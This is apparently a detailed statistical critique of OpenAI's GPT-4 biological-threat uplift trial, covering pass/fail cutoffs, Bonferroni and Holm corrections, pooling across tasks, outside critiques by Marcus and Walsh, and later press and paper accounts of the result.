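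The main argument for a cutoff is that a large trial can detect an average improvement too small for any patient to notice. The US Food and Drug Administration made this point in draft guidance quoted by Snapinn and Jiang. The agency distinguished a change in the group's average from a change that would matter to an individual, and it allowed researchers to define responders if they set the criteria in advance and had evidence for them. OpenAI used a cutoff for much the same reason.

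Pass rates are also easier to understand. Peacock, Lo and Sauzet (2015), in *Making core outcomes more clinically meaningful*, give the example of lung function, where the share of patients in the lowest range may mean more to a doctor than a difference in averages. They add that dichotomizing requires a larger sample and may distort the true difference. *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials* points out that fixed thresholds also help different doctors reach the same decision from the same measurement. A safety team deciding whether to release a model might want a fixed threshold for the same reason.

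One commenter on van Zwet's post answered this last argument with an analogy. A coach has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether a runner makes the Olympic team, but she doesn't replace her stopwatch with one that reads only "fast" or "slow". Similarly, a company can make a yes-or-no decision about a model without first reducing every plan to a pass or a fail.

Snapinn and Jiang argue against the main defence of cutoffs. A test on pass rates, like a test on averages, only checks whether there is any difference at all. With 60,000 people per arm, a rise in the pass rate from 44% to 44.5% would be statistically significant, however demanding the cutoff. To show that an effect is large enough to matter, a researcher has to test whether it exceeds some minimum size. In the first invented trial, the difference at a cutoff of 6 was 24 percentage points. If the smallest worrying increase were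 10 percentage points, the one-sided p-value for exceeding it would be about 0.15. The trial therefore gives some evidence of an increase, but much weaker evidence that the increase is large enough to be worrying.

They also object to the word "responder", because it implies that the treatment caused the patient's improvement. If 30% of patients improve on a drug and 30% improve on a placebo, the drug probably did nothing for any of them. Similarly, a pass by someone who used the model doesn't show that the model caused it. In the invented trial, 17 people scored at least 6 with the model and 11 did without it, so the best estimate is that the model added six passes overall. The trial can't show whether the model helped six people pass or, say, helped eight pass and caused two to fail.

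Their strongest objection is that most cutoffs are arbitrary. A diet study might count a weight loss of 5.1% as a response and 4.9% as a failure, though the two are practically the same. It would then treat losses of 5.1% and 20% as equal. But they consider an analysis of pass rates highly relevant, even if it has less statistical power, when the cutoff has real consequences, such as a test result that determines whether a patient needs surgery.

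The closest thing to such a cutoff on OpenAI's scale is 10, the score for a completed task. A plan either works or doesn't, and the scores are meant to reflect that yes-or-no outcome. But nobody has shown that plans start to work at a score of 8, so an 8 is more like the 5% weight loss than the test result that leads to surgery.

Some researchers defend dichotomizing as a stricter test, arguing that an effect must be real if it is still significant after so much information is discarded. MacCallum and colleagues reply that the same logic would favor smaller samples and less reliable measurements. The defense is even weaker for a safety evaluation, where a stricter test is more likely to miss a dangerous model.

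Snapinn and Jiang recommend separating the test for an effect from the judgment of its importance. Researchers should usually test for an effect using the original scores, unless they have reason to expect that pass rates will have more power. They should then judge the effect's importance from the difference in averages and the pass rates at several cutoffs. In the first invented trial, they would report a significant difference of 0.88 points, then all six rows of the cutoff table, without treating any one row as the result. OpenAI came fairly close to this when it compared average scores first and then reported passes at 7, 8, 9 and 10, though it tested for significance again at each cutoff.

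## One pooled test or many separate ones

OpenAI compared its two arms on every task and every outcome, in both cohorts. The more comparisons a trial makes, the more likely at least one will favour the model by chance, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each. This requirement is the main reason it reported no significant uplift in accuracy. OpenAI says a single test of total accuracy would have shown a significant uplift.

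### What the Bonferroni correction protects against

If researchers run five independent tests on a useless model at the 0.05 level, they have about a 23% chance of at least one significant result. With 10 tests the chance is about 40%, and with 50 it is about 92%. Drug regulators face the same problem, because a company that measures enough symptoms will eventually find one that its drug seems to improve. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) starts from a stricter level of 0.025 for a result in the drug's favour. Even at that level, a useless drug tested on 10 independent outcomes has a 22% chance of at least one apparent success.

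The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.005 rather than 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive can't be greater than the sum of the chances on the separate tests, which is 10 × 0.005, or 0.05. This is true whether or not the tests are independent.

The drawback is that real effects also have to meet this standard, which may be stricter than necessary. If 10 outcomes always gave the same result, testing all of them would carry the same 5% chance of a false positive as testing one, but Bonferroni would still divide the significance level by 10.

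A trial needs a correction if its researchers would announce an effect after a significant result on any of several outcomes. According to the FDA guidance, it doesn't need one if they name a single main outcome in advance or require a significant effect on every outcome. Requiring an effect on every outcome would be a poor fit for a safety test, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a model's effect on each of five independent tasks would have only a 33% chance of detecting all five effects.

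### Footnote C

OpenAI does not state how many tests it corrected for or what the corrected significance level was. Its t-tests covered five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts. If it corrected for all 50 tests, the level would be 0.001. If it counted only the 10 tests on accuracy, the level would be 0.005. Both levels are inferences from the trial's design.

OpenAI reported that the differences in accuracy were not significant, but added in footnote C that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". It gave no p-value and didn't specify which difference it meant. The sentence before the footnote gives two, 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students.

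The footnote probably refers to the experts or to both cohorts together, because the students' difference is so small. With 25 people per arm, their difference of 0.25 points is significant in a one-sided t-test only if the standard deviation of their five-task averages is below about 0.5 points, which would require the students to score remarkably alike. The experts' difference of 0.88 points is significant if the standard deviation is below about 1.9. OpenAI may also have combined the cohorts, which would give an average difference of about 0.57 points with 50 people per arm. That would be significant if the standard deviation within each cohort were below about 1.7.

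With the footnote included, OpenAI analysed accuracy in four ways:

| What OpenAI compared | Tasks | Significance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Separately | Corrected, value not stated | Not significant |
| Scores | Pooled | Uncorrected, presumably 0.05 | Significant |
| Passes | Separately | Not stated | Not significant |
| Passes | Pooled | Not stated | Not significant |

The first two rows differ in both how they treat the tasks and the significance level. The second and fourth rows both pool the tasks, so comparing them would show how converting scores to pass/fail affected the result, if OpenAI judged both at the same significance level and for the same people.

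OpenAI's text doesn't show whether it corrected the significance level for the pass totals. The experts' "moderately large" effect sizes on those totals may have just missed significance at 0.05, or OpenAI may have used a corrected level. If it corrected the level for the pass totals but not for the total scores, the correction explains part of the contrast between the two rows.

Converting scores to pass/fail could have produced the contrast even without the correction. Suppose the scores on each task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, each person's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, and 10% of unassisted experts pass each task. If the model adds 0.88 points on every task, the typical *t* is about 1.9 for the average scores (one-sided p = 0.03) and about 1.4 for the pass totals (p = 0.08). The same uplift would then be significant at the 0.05 level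 only in the analysis of average scores.

### Why pooling makes an effect easier to detect

One task gives a rough measure of how well someone does with a model, because they may happen to know the topic or misread the question. Over five tasks, some of that luck cancels out. The amount that cancels depends on the correlation between tasks, *ρ*, which is 0 if a person's score on one task doesn't help predict their score on another, and 1 if it predicts that score perfectly.

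Suppose each task's scores have variance *σ*² (the square of the standard deviation) and every pair of tasks has the same correlation.

1. The variance of a person's total is the sum of the five variances plus a term for each pair of tasks. This comes to 5*σ*² + 20*ρσ*².
2. The average is the total divided by 5, so its variance is the total's variance divided by 25, or *σ*²(1 + 4*ρ*)/5.
3. With *ρ* = 0.3, this is 0.44*σ*². The standard deviation of the average is therefore about 0.66 times that of a single task.
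4. If the model adds the same number of points on every task, it adds that number to the average too. The difference stays the same while the chance variation shrinks, so *t* grows by a factor of 1/0.66, or about 1.5.

For example, suppose a trial with 25 people per arm finds *t* = 1.6 on each of the five tasks. Each one-sided p-value is about 0.06, so no task is significant even without a correction. This is the result of pooling them:

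| Correlation between tasks | *t* for the five-task average | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, pooling five unconvincing results gives one fairly convincing result. A single task would need a *t* of about 2.7 to be significant at a corrected level of 0.005, or about 3.3 at 0.001. If the correlation is 1, the extra tasks add no information and pooling doesn't help.

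The pooled test has to compare people, not answers, which means averaging each expert's five scores first. If all 250 answers from the 50 experts were entered in a t-test as if 250 different people had written them, a correlation of 0.3 between answers by the same expert would make *t* about 1.5 times too large. A useless model would then appear to give a significant uplift about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

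### What the correction cost OpenAI

The next table shows the smallest effect that a trial with 25 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting. It again assumes a standard deviation of 2.5 points on each task and a correlation of 0.3. The effect sizes use a bell-curve approximation, and exact calculations for a t-test give values a few percent higher.

| Test | Level | *t* needed | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations of one task | In points | People per arm needed to detect 0.88 points |
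|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, uncorrected | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 100 |
| One task, corrected for 10 tests | 0.005 | 2.7 | 0.97 | 2.4 | 190 |
| One task, corrected for 50 tests | 0.001 | 3.3 | 1.11 | 2.8 | 250 |
| Average of five tasks | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 45 |

If OpenAI corrected for 50 tests, GPT-4 would have had to raise scores on a task by nearly 3 points out of 10 for the trial to reliably detect the effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that researchers state clearly what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to detect. OpenAI said that only very large effects were detectable, but readers would have known how large if it had also given a figure like this one.

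A trial with five tests also has five chances to detect an effect, so the power of one test understates the trial's chance of detecting any. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, call the chance of detecting an effect on one particular outcome marginal power, and the chance of detecting at least one real effect disjunctive power. Disjunctive power is more relevant if help at any stage would be a concern. If the true uplift is 0.88 points on every task, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the experts' five accuracy tests is significant at the 0.005 level, and a 12% chance at the 0.001 level. The pooled test has a 58% chance, which is better but still not very good.

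Footnote C therefore makes two changes. Under these assumptions, an uplift of 0.88 points typically gives a *t* of about 1.2 on a single task, which is not significant even without a correction. Pooling raises it to about 1.9, which is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.005. If OpenAI had pooled the tasks but still tested all five outcomes in both cohorts, the corrected significance level for those 10 tests would have been 0.005, and OpenAI would probably have reported no significant uplift again.

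The footnote's result therefore depends on treating total accuracy as the only outcome. That is reasonable, since accuracy was the outcome most closely tied to whether a plan would work. But OpenAI doesn't say it made this choice before seeing the scores, and a test chosen afterwards because it is significant protects much less against chance results. The footnote is good evidence that the correction mattered and moderate evidence that GPT-4 raised accuracy.

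### How strict a safety trial should be

Walsh called the correction the core objection to OpenAI's analysis, and Marcus argued that the trial's main question did not require one. More recent advice on uplift trials is divided.

Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections for multiple testing, because strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". They ask researchers to publish corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, even if a trial has only one test, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It also recommends describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of significant or not significant.

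The disagreement is largely about what happens after a positive result. The guidelines cover all kinds of AI trials, including productivity studies, where a false claim might mislead other researchers and employers for years. A positive result in OpenAI's trial was meant to prompt caution and further testing. The lenient approach makes more sense if a false alarm leads only to a larger trial while a missed effect leads to the release of a dangerous model, but less sense if a single positive result would block a release indefinitely.

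Both sides want researchers to report more than whether a result is significant. If the exact p-value for total accuracy were reported as 0.03, for example, readers could apply either a 0.05 or a 0.005 threshold and draw their own conclusions. They can't do this with footnote C, which states only that the difference would be significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety. They recommend equivalence tests, which assume a worrying effect exists unless the data rule it out. Suppose an uplift of 1 point would be worrying. Under the assumptions above, the 90% confidence interval for the experts' average uplift runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 points. The trial can't rule out an uplift of 1 point, so it would fail the equivalence test, with or without a Bonferroni correction on the original tests.

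### What pooling can hide

An average over tasks works best if the model helps about equally with all of them. If it instead adds 2.5 points on formulation and nothing on the other four tasks, a separate test of formulation would typically give a *t* of 3.5, which is significant even at the 0.001 level. But the five-task average would rise by only half a point, with a *t* of about 1.1 and a p-value of about 0.15, so the pooled test would probably miss the effect.

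This kind of effect could matter a great deal. A person who already knew how to do four of the five stages might be able to complete all five with a model that solved the fifth, but would gain nothing from one that only helped a little with the other four.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled average. If a model adds 2 points on two of five tasks, removes 2 points on two others and has no effect on the fifth, the average doesn't change. The model can still affect risk. Someone who needed help only with the first two tasks would be better off with it, while someone who relied on it for all five might fail because of its mistakes.

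The FDA guidance describes the same problem in drug trials that count several events as one outcome. One kidney trial combined a doubling of creatinine in the blood (a sign of declining kidney function), kidney failure and death. Doubled creatinine made up 52% of the first events and death 29%. A drug could therefore improve the combined outcome mainly by preventing the least serious event, even while making a more serious one more common. The FDA advises researchers to always examine the components as well. They don't need to correct for these extra comparisons if they only want to understand an effect that the combined test has already shown.

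OpenAI's pass totals have a similar weakness. Few people scored 9 or higher on any task except ideation, so a pass total at that cutoff would mostly measure ideation.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for taking several well-defined measurements at key points of a procedure, rather than making a yes-or-no test of uplift the goal. Researchers could then see how the model changes what people do. The measurements would also show where the model helps, which a total score can't, but each one will be imprecise in a small trial.

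### Pooling tasks is different from pooling dimensions

Footnote C pools the five tasks within one dimension, accuracy. A researcher could also pool dimensions, for instance by averaging accuracy, completeness and innovation on each task. Both kinds of pooling reduce the number of tests, but pooling dimensions is harder to justify.

Different tasks give a person several chances to show the same ability, while scores on different dimensions of one answer may share much of the same luck. If the model improves every score equally, averaging accuracy and completeness scores that have a correlation of 0.8 raises *t* by only about 5%, while averaging scores from five tasks with a correlation of 0.3 raises it by about 50%.

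Adding a dimension that the model doesn't affect can make a pooled test less sensitive. Experts gained 0.88 points on accuracy and 0.82 on completeness. If their gain on innovation were exactly zero, the average gain over the three dimensions would be 0.57 points. With equal standard deviations and correlations of 0.5 between dimensions, *t* would be about a fifth lower than for accuracy alone.

A combined score is also hard to interpret. The guidelines for AI trials warn that AI may raise scores by making answers more fluent or wordy, without improving the ability researchers want to measure. OpenAI suspected this had happened with its completeness scores. If completeness counted toward the total, a longer answer could look more dangerous than a shorter one. Time taken and self-rated difficulty would be even odder to include, because researchers would have to decide how many minutes saved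 equal one point of accuracy.

### Holm's method and a single primary outcome

Researchers who want to test tasks separately can use a less wasteful correction than Bonferroni. Holm's method works through the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tasks and an overall level of 0.05, the steps are:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, or 0.01, as in the Bonferroni correction.
2. If it is below that level, compare the next one with 0.05/4, or 0.0125.
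3. Continue with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stop at the first p-value that is not low enough. That result and all the remaining ones are not significant.

Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20. Only the first is significant with Bonferroni. With Holm's method the first three are, because 0.011 is below 0.0125 and 0.015 is below 0.0167. The fourth is above 0.025, so the procedure stops there. The threshold can rise after each significant result because, if that effect is real, fewer tasks remain on which a false positive is possible. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method is valid however the tasks are correlated.

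Holm's method would not have changed OpenAI's result. It holds the smallest p-value to the same threshold as Bonferroni, and none of OpenAI's p-values was low enough to pass. Because they share this first step, the two methods have the same chance of detecting at least one effect, as Vickerstaff and colleagues found. Holm's method only makes it easier to detect more effects after the first.

Hochberg's method starts with the largest p-value, while Holm's starts with the smallest. If all five p-values are 0.04, Hochberg's method counts all five as significant and Holm's counts none. Hochberg's method suits a model that helps a little with everything, but it controls false positives only under certain assumptions about how the tests are related. In simulations with two to four outcomes, Vickerstaff and colleagues found that it had only slightly more power than Bonferroni.

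A simpler solution is to choose one primary outcome before the trial starts and base the main conclusion on it. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance*, a guide to evaluating medical trials, says that researchers should publish a ranking of their outcomes, preferably before assigning participants to arms. OpenAI could have named the experts' average accuracy as its primary outcome and tested it at 0.05. If that result was significant, OpenAI could have used Holm's method to look for effects on individual tasks. It could have reported the other outcomes descriptively, without claiming significance.

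An outcome chosen in advance can still be a poor one. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used completion of all three core tasks as the single primary outcome, which prevented them from picking the most striking task afterwards. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three, so the primary outcome had little power to detect a modest uplift. They also reported each task separately, and those results were needed to see whether the model helped people who completed fewer than three.

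Researchers can also divide the significance level between a pooled test and separate ones. The FDA guidance allows unequal shares if researchers fix them in advance. For instance, they could test the five-task average at 0.04 and each of the five tasks at 0.002, for a total of 0.05. The table compares this plan with two simpler ones for 25 people per arm, under the same assumptions as before. The percentages are approximate chances of at least one significant result.

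| Plan | Model adds 0.88 points on every task | Model adds 2.5 points on one task only |
|---|---|---|
| One test of the average at 0.05 | 58% | 28% |
| Five separate tests at 0.01 | 42% | 87% |
| Average at 0.04, five tasks at 0.002 | At least 54% | At least 69% |

Compared with testing only the average, the divided plan is a few percentage points less likely to detect a small general benefit but more than twice as likely to detect a large benefit at one stage. The trade is worthwhile for a developer that doesn't know in advance which kind of help its model might give.

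## Outside readings of OpenAI's scores

In February 2024, soon after OpenAI published its trial, Marcus wrote a long critique of it. He called the method a reasonable start and accepted the scores, but he objected to the analysis because he thought an unnecessary correction had hidden a worrying uplift.

Marcus reread OpenAI's charts and tables and got opinions from two acquaintances with statistical training, but he didn't run any tests. Walsh (2024) didn't recompute anything either. OpenAI offers its raw data for download, but nobody seems to have published an independent reanalysis, so the outside arguments about this trial rest on OpenAI's figures.

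### One question or many

Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who run many tests without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one comes out significant. He wrote that OpenAI had started with the obvious question of whether a model makes people more accurate. He called the result the reverse of p-hacking (running tests until a weak result looks significant) and thought it was probably an accident.

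He is right that a single test chosen in advance needs no correction. But OpenAI never says it chose one. It asked a separate question about each of its five outcomes, and it would presumably have reported a significant result for any of them. Its stated aim was to find out whether a model gives people more access to dangerous information, and completeness measures that about as directly as accuracy does. Even someone who chose accuracy would still have to decide whether to test the experts, the students or both groups together.

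Accuracy is the most natural choice, so correcting for all 50 comparisons seems too strict for Marcus's question. The separate tests are useful for finding which stages the model helps with, and some correction is appropriate there. OpenAI mistakenly used the results of those tests as its headline answer to Marcus's question.

Marcus also claimed that a simple t-test on all the accuracy scores together would be significant. OpenAI says in footnote C that total accuracy would have been significant in an uncorrected test, which supports his claim. He calls the footnote "extremely dubious", although it is his only direct evidence for the claim.

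One of his acquaintances went further and predicted that an analysis of covariance would show a "massively significant" effect, because nine of the ten comparisons between arms (five tasks in two cohorts) favoured the model. This method compares averages after adjusting for another characteristic of the participants, such as prior knowledge. Adjusting for a variable that has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy raises *t* by about 15%. OpenAI collected background information but found that prior experience with language models had no effect on accuracy, so adjusting for it would probably help little.

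The nine comparisons don't justify the word "massively" either, because they show only the direction of each difference. The average difference is about 0.57 points with both cohorts combined. The p-value would be below 0.001 only if the standard deviation of people's five-task averages within each cohort were below about 0.9 points. Under the assumptions used earlier (a standard deviation of 2.5 points per task and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks), the standard deviation of those averages would be about 1.7 points, and the p-value would be about 0.05.

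Marcus complained that OpenAI reported neither its p-value nor the test it used. OpenAI's appendix does name the tests, but it doesn't give a p-value for total accuracy, which is the number most important to his argument.

He was also right that a non-significant result can't prove that GPT-4 has no effect. But his claim that a larger sample would remove any doubt about significance assumes that the true uplift is close to the observed one. A trial with 100 experts per arm would typically give a *t* of about 3.7 if the true uplift is 0.88 points, but only 1.3 if it is 0.3 points. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's data are compatible with either value.

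### The cutoff as a count of correct answers

Marcus called the cutoff of 8 arbitrary and said that cutoffs throw away information. Both criticisms largely hold. OpenAI found that too few people scored 9 or 10 for those cutoffs to be useful, but it gave no reason for choosing 8 over 7. A high cutoff can also discard most of the information in the scores.

But he described it as a cutoff for people who got at least 8 of 10 "correct", as on a ten-question quiz. The scores were grades on a rubric, and missing one early step could rule out a pass. Some people below the cutoff may therefore have known more than their scores reflected, which strengthens his case against the cutoff.

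He also pointed out that a real group could work together for months and learn from trial and error, so it is not very comforting that few participants reached 8. OpenAI likewise notes that its participants worked alone for at most five hours and that their version of GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. More time and teamwork would help both arms, so the gap between them could grow or shrink. Better tools for GPT-4 would help only the assisted arm and would probably increase the uplift.

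### Five tasks in the same direction

Marcus rejected the cutoff but used it for his two most striking figures. At a cutoff of 8, he wrote, experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%), and called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results aren't independent the way coin flips are. If chance put several unusually strong biologists in the assisted arm, that arm would tend to come out ahead on every task. The table shows how often the assisted arm would lead on all five tasks if the model gave no help, assuming the researchers compared average scores and the scores followed a bell curve. The last column covers the wider pattern that Marcus's acquaintance noticed and treats the two cohorts as independent.

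| Correlation between tasks | Assisted experts ahead on all five tasks | Assisted arms ahead in at least nine of ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 8% |

For average scores, five out of five is much weaker evidence than it would be if the tasks were independent coin flips. But Marcus was counting passes, and two arms can tie on passes. If 10% of experts would pass each task in either arm, the arms tie on a given task about 19% of the time, and a single tie means the assisted arm can't lead on all five. Passes are also less strongly correlated across tasks than scores are. The assisted arm would have more passes on all five tasks about 3% of the time if the correlation between scores were 0.3, and about 5% of the time if it were 0.5. Marcus left out both ties and correlation, and his figure is roughly right only because their effects nearly cancel.

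Marcus also picked the experts after seeing the results for both cohorts. If each cohort has a 3% chance of a clean sweep, the chance of at least one clean sweep is about 6%. It was reasonable to look at the experts separately, since only they had a version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing. But Marcus's reason was that few students reached the cutoff, which he could know only from the scores.

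### Four passes against one

Marcus also reported that experts were four times as likely to succeed at formulation with GPT-4. This ratio is based on just five experts who passed, four with the model and one without it. "Succeed" is also too strong, because a score of 8 or more counted as a pass, but only a 10 meant the task was complete.

Formulation was one of five tasks, and nothing in OpenAI's design singled it out. Suppose GPT-4 doesn't help and 10% of experts in each arm pass each task. On any one task, there is about a 6% chance that at least four assisted experts pass and that they outnumber the unassisted experts who pass by at least four to one. Over five independent tasks, the chance of this happening at least once is about 28%, so a fourfold ratio on one of them is not very surprising.

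Marcus treated the ratio as a reason for a follow-up rather than as a finding. He asked for more experts and a single preregistered test (one the researchers commit to publicly before collecting data) without a Bonferroni correction.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a similar design but tested novices rather than experts. They chose the sample size for one primary analysis, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with language models. About 75 people per arm would then give 90% power. The experts and forecasters they surveyed expected lower rates, 12.0% and 27.0%. Fewer than 7% of the internet arm completed the tasks, so the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A single preregistered test avoids the argument about corrections, but it can still be inconclusive if few people pass.

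### OpenAI on false negatives

Marcus argued that with biological weapons even a tiny effect could be "world-changing". That is a good reason to accept more false alarms if that means missing fewer real effects, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 has an effect.

OpenAI made nearly the same argument. It noted that many statistical methods aim to prevent false positives and p-hacking, but that in risk evaluations a false negative may do far more harm than a false positive. It warned against relying only on statistical significance, and it took its results as a sign that research-only GPT-4 may improve experts' access to information about biological threats.

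An example shows how much this could change the choice of test. Suppose half of all models add 0.88 points to experts' accuracy on every task and half add nothing, and a missed effect costs 10 units while a false alarm costs 1. With 25 people per arm and the same assumptions as before, the options compare like this:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of missing a real effect | Chance of a false alarm if there is none | Average cost per model |
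|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five separate tests significant at 0.001 | 88% | 0.5% | 4.4 |
| Five-task average significant at 0.05 | 42% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Five-task average significant at 0.20 | 15% | 20% | 0.9 |

The penalties for each kind of error are invented, and a company that has to delay a product might weigh a false alarm much more heavily. But if a missed effect is even a few times worse than a false alarm, the strictest rule is the worst of the three.

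OpenAI left this problem to future evaluations. In its summary, it said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" and that the differences were not statistically significant. It reported the significant result for total accuracy only in a footnote at the end of the page.

OpenAI doesn't explain this emphasis. One likely reason is that it had no agreed threshold for dangerous performance, so statistical significance was the only ready-made rule for interpreting the scores. Dropping the correction after seeing the data would also have looked like p-hacking. A reassuring result is also convenient for a company that sells the model, and Walsh warned that a perceived conflict of interest will linger if AI companies fund their own studies. There is no evidence that this commercial interest affected OpenAI's wording, and the company published both the footnote and the data.

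"At most" is hard to defend because it suggests an upper limit, which a non-significant result doesn't establish. The confidence interval calculated earlier for the experts reached 1.7 points, almost twice the observed uplift.

### Walsh's comparison with RAND

Walsh discussed OpenAI's trial together with one by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND asked 15 groups of three people to plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot, and found no significant difference between the two sets of plans. Walsh thought both studies had too many limitations to be conclusive.

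He wrote that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the correction, but footnote C applies only to total accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say whether completeness or any individual task would have passed an uncorrected test.

His point about sample size is sounder: the same differences could have been significant with many more people.

Walsh thought that even "mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" may be an overstatement, since participants only had to find information and write it down. He thought OpenAI's summary made the scores sound more like real capability than they were. Marcus thought the summary understated the effect on the scores, which is compatible with Walsh's objection.

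He was mistaken in saying that OpenAI used just one threat scenario. Each of the five tasks involved a different process and biological agent, so the average is slightly more general than he suggested. But because each stage had only one task, nobody can tell whether a large uplift on formulation, for example, would come from the stage or from the particular agent.

Walsh also wanted researchers to study what the scores leave out. RAND's graders judged none of the plans likely to succeed, but the plans may have failed for different reasons, and those reasons could suggest ways to prevent misuse. One RAND group that was very experienced with language models scored almost twice as high as comparable groups. Its members were also good at interpreting academic literature, so the model may not explain their score. RAND concluded that the people in a group seemed to matter more than whether they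 had a chatbot. In OpenAI's trial, large differences between people would make it harder to detect an uplift of less than a point.

### Experts who barely outscored students

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in an online comment that, as far as he could tell from a quick reading, experts did not score notably higher than students when both had only the internet. He had expected a large gap. Without one, it is unclear whether the scores measure the knowledge that makes someone dangerous.

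Comparing experts' scores with novices' is a useful check on a test of biological planning, because people with a PhD in biology should normally score higher than people who have taken one or two courses. If they don't, a higher score in the assisted arm may not mean much either.

OpenAI's text suggests that there was some gap between unassisted students and unassisted experts, since GPT-4 brought students up to the experts' level on magnification and formulation. But the gap can't have been very large. The students' average uplift of 0.25 points over five tasks comes to 1.25 points in total. Unless GPT-4 lowered their scores on other tasks, they gained at most 1.25 points on magnification and formulation combined, or an average of a little over 0.6 points on each.

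There are several possible explanations:

- The students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had planned, and for this reason the company declined to compare the two cohorts.
- A PhD in biology doesn't make someone an expert on these tasks, which may require very specialised knowledge.
- Internet access may have closed much of the gap. OpenAI was surprised by how easily people could find detailed instructions online.
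- Chance may have hidden a real difference. With 25 people in each group and the same assumptions as before, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 0.9 points either way.

If search engines already give students most of what experts know, a small uplift from GPT-4 is believable, and the main obstacles for an attacker are probably in the laboratory. If the rubric is instead bad at detecting knowledge, GPT-4 may have helped more than the scores show. The raw data could show the size of the gap, but choosing between these explanations would require another test, such as giving the same tasks to specialists who work on these agents.

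### How later accounts describe the result

Most early news coverage followed OpenAI's summary. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result "good news, sort of".

Gizmodo reported the experts' 0.88-point increase as an "8.8% increase in accuracy". A percentage increase depends on the starting score. If the unassisted experts averaged 5, for example, the increase would be about 18%. Rubric points also can't be converted into a percentage of correct information.

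VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation* reported that GPT-4 made no significant difference except for a slight increase in the students' accuracy. That increase was not significant either, and the experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much. VentureBeat also attributed to OpenAI the conclusion that current models pose no substantial risk compared with the internet, but this conclusion does not appear on OpenAI's page.

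*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly reports the average differences and notes that they were not statistically significant. It then concludes that GPT-4 is no riskier than online search and presents this as an antidote to unfounded fears. But the trial compared search alone with search plus GPT-4, so it did not test GPT-4 against search. The group with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher, and although chance could explain that difference, the result does not show that GPT-4 had no effect.

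The same step appears in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small trial of whether Beam helps novices plan more than another model, Kimi K3, does. The report acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, yet it concludes that neither model offers material uplift. A comparison between two models can't establish this on its own, because both could help a great deal and still produce similar scores.

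*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, is more careful. It lists OpenAI's trial as finding "no statistically significant uplift", which matches OpenAI's own summary but leaves out the result for total accuracy. The review adds that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. Together, several such results aren't evidence of no effect, and they can even be evidence of an effect. If two independent trials each favoured the model with a one-sided p-value of 0.08, a standard method of combining them would give about 0.02.

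*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Amazon researchers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, describes this trial inconsistently. In their review of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI relied on qualitative judgments "without control groups, randomization, or predefined statistical thresholds", citing this trial. But a table in their appendix lists it as a randomised controlled trial of 100 people, with Bonferroni, Mann-Whitney and Barnard's tests.

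The appendix is right about the design. The complaint about predefined thresholds is more reasonable, since OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose the cutoff of 8 before seeing the scores. The same passage says RAND's study tested GPT-4, although RAND didn't name its models and the appendix lists them as anonymised. Gupta and colleagues may have mixed up the two studies.

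## Cutoffs and ratios in later uplift trials

OpenAI ran a similar trial for its next model, GPT-4o, and published the results as pass rates. Anthropic later divided one arm's average score by the other's, and Amazon required a minimum gain on the scoring scale. These rules can lead to different conclusions about the same plans, and some make certain conclusions impossible however the plans score.

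### GPT-4o: pass rates without a stated cutoff

The trial in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covered the same five stages, and Gryphon Scientific again helped design the questions and rubrics. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to one of three arms: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that answered without refusing. Because all three arms included both experts and novices, OpenAI could separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals, which it couldn't do in the GPT-4 trial.

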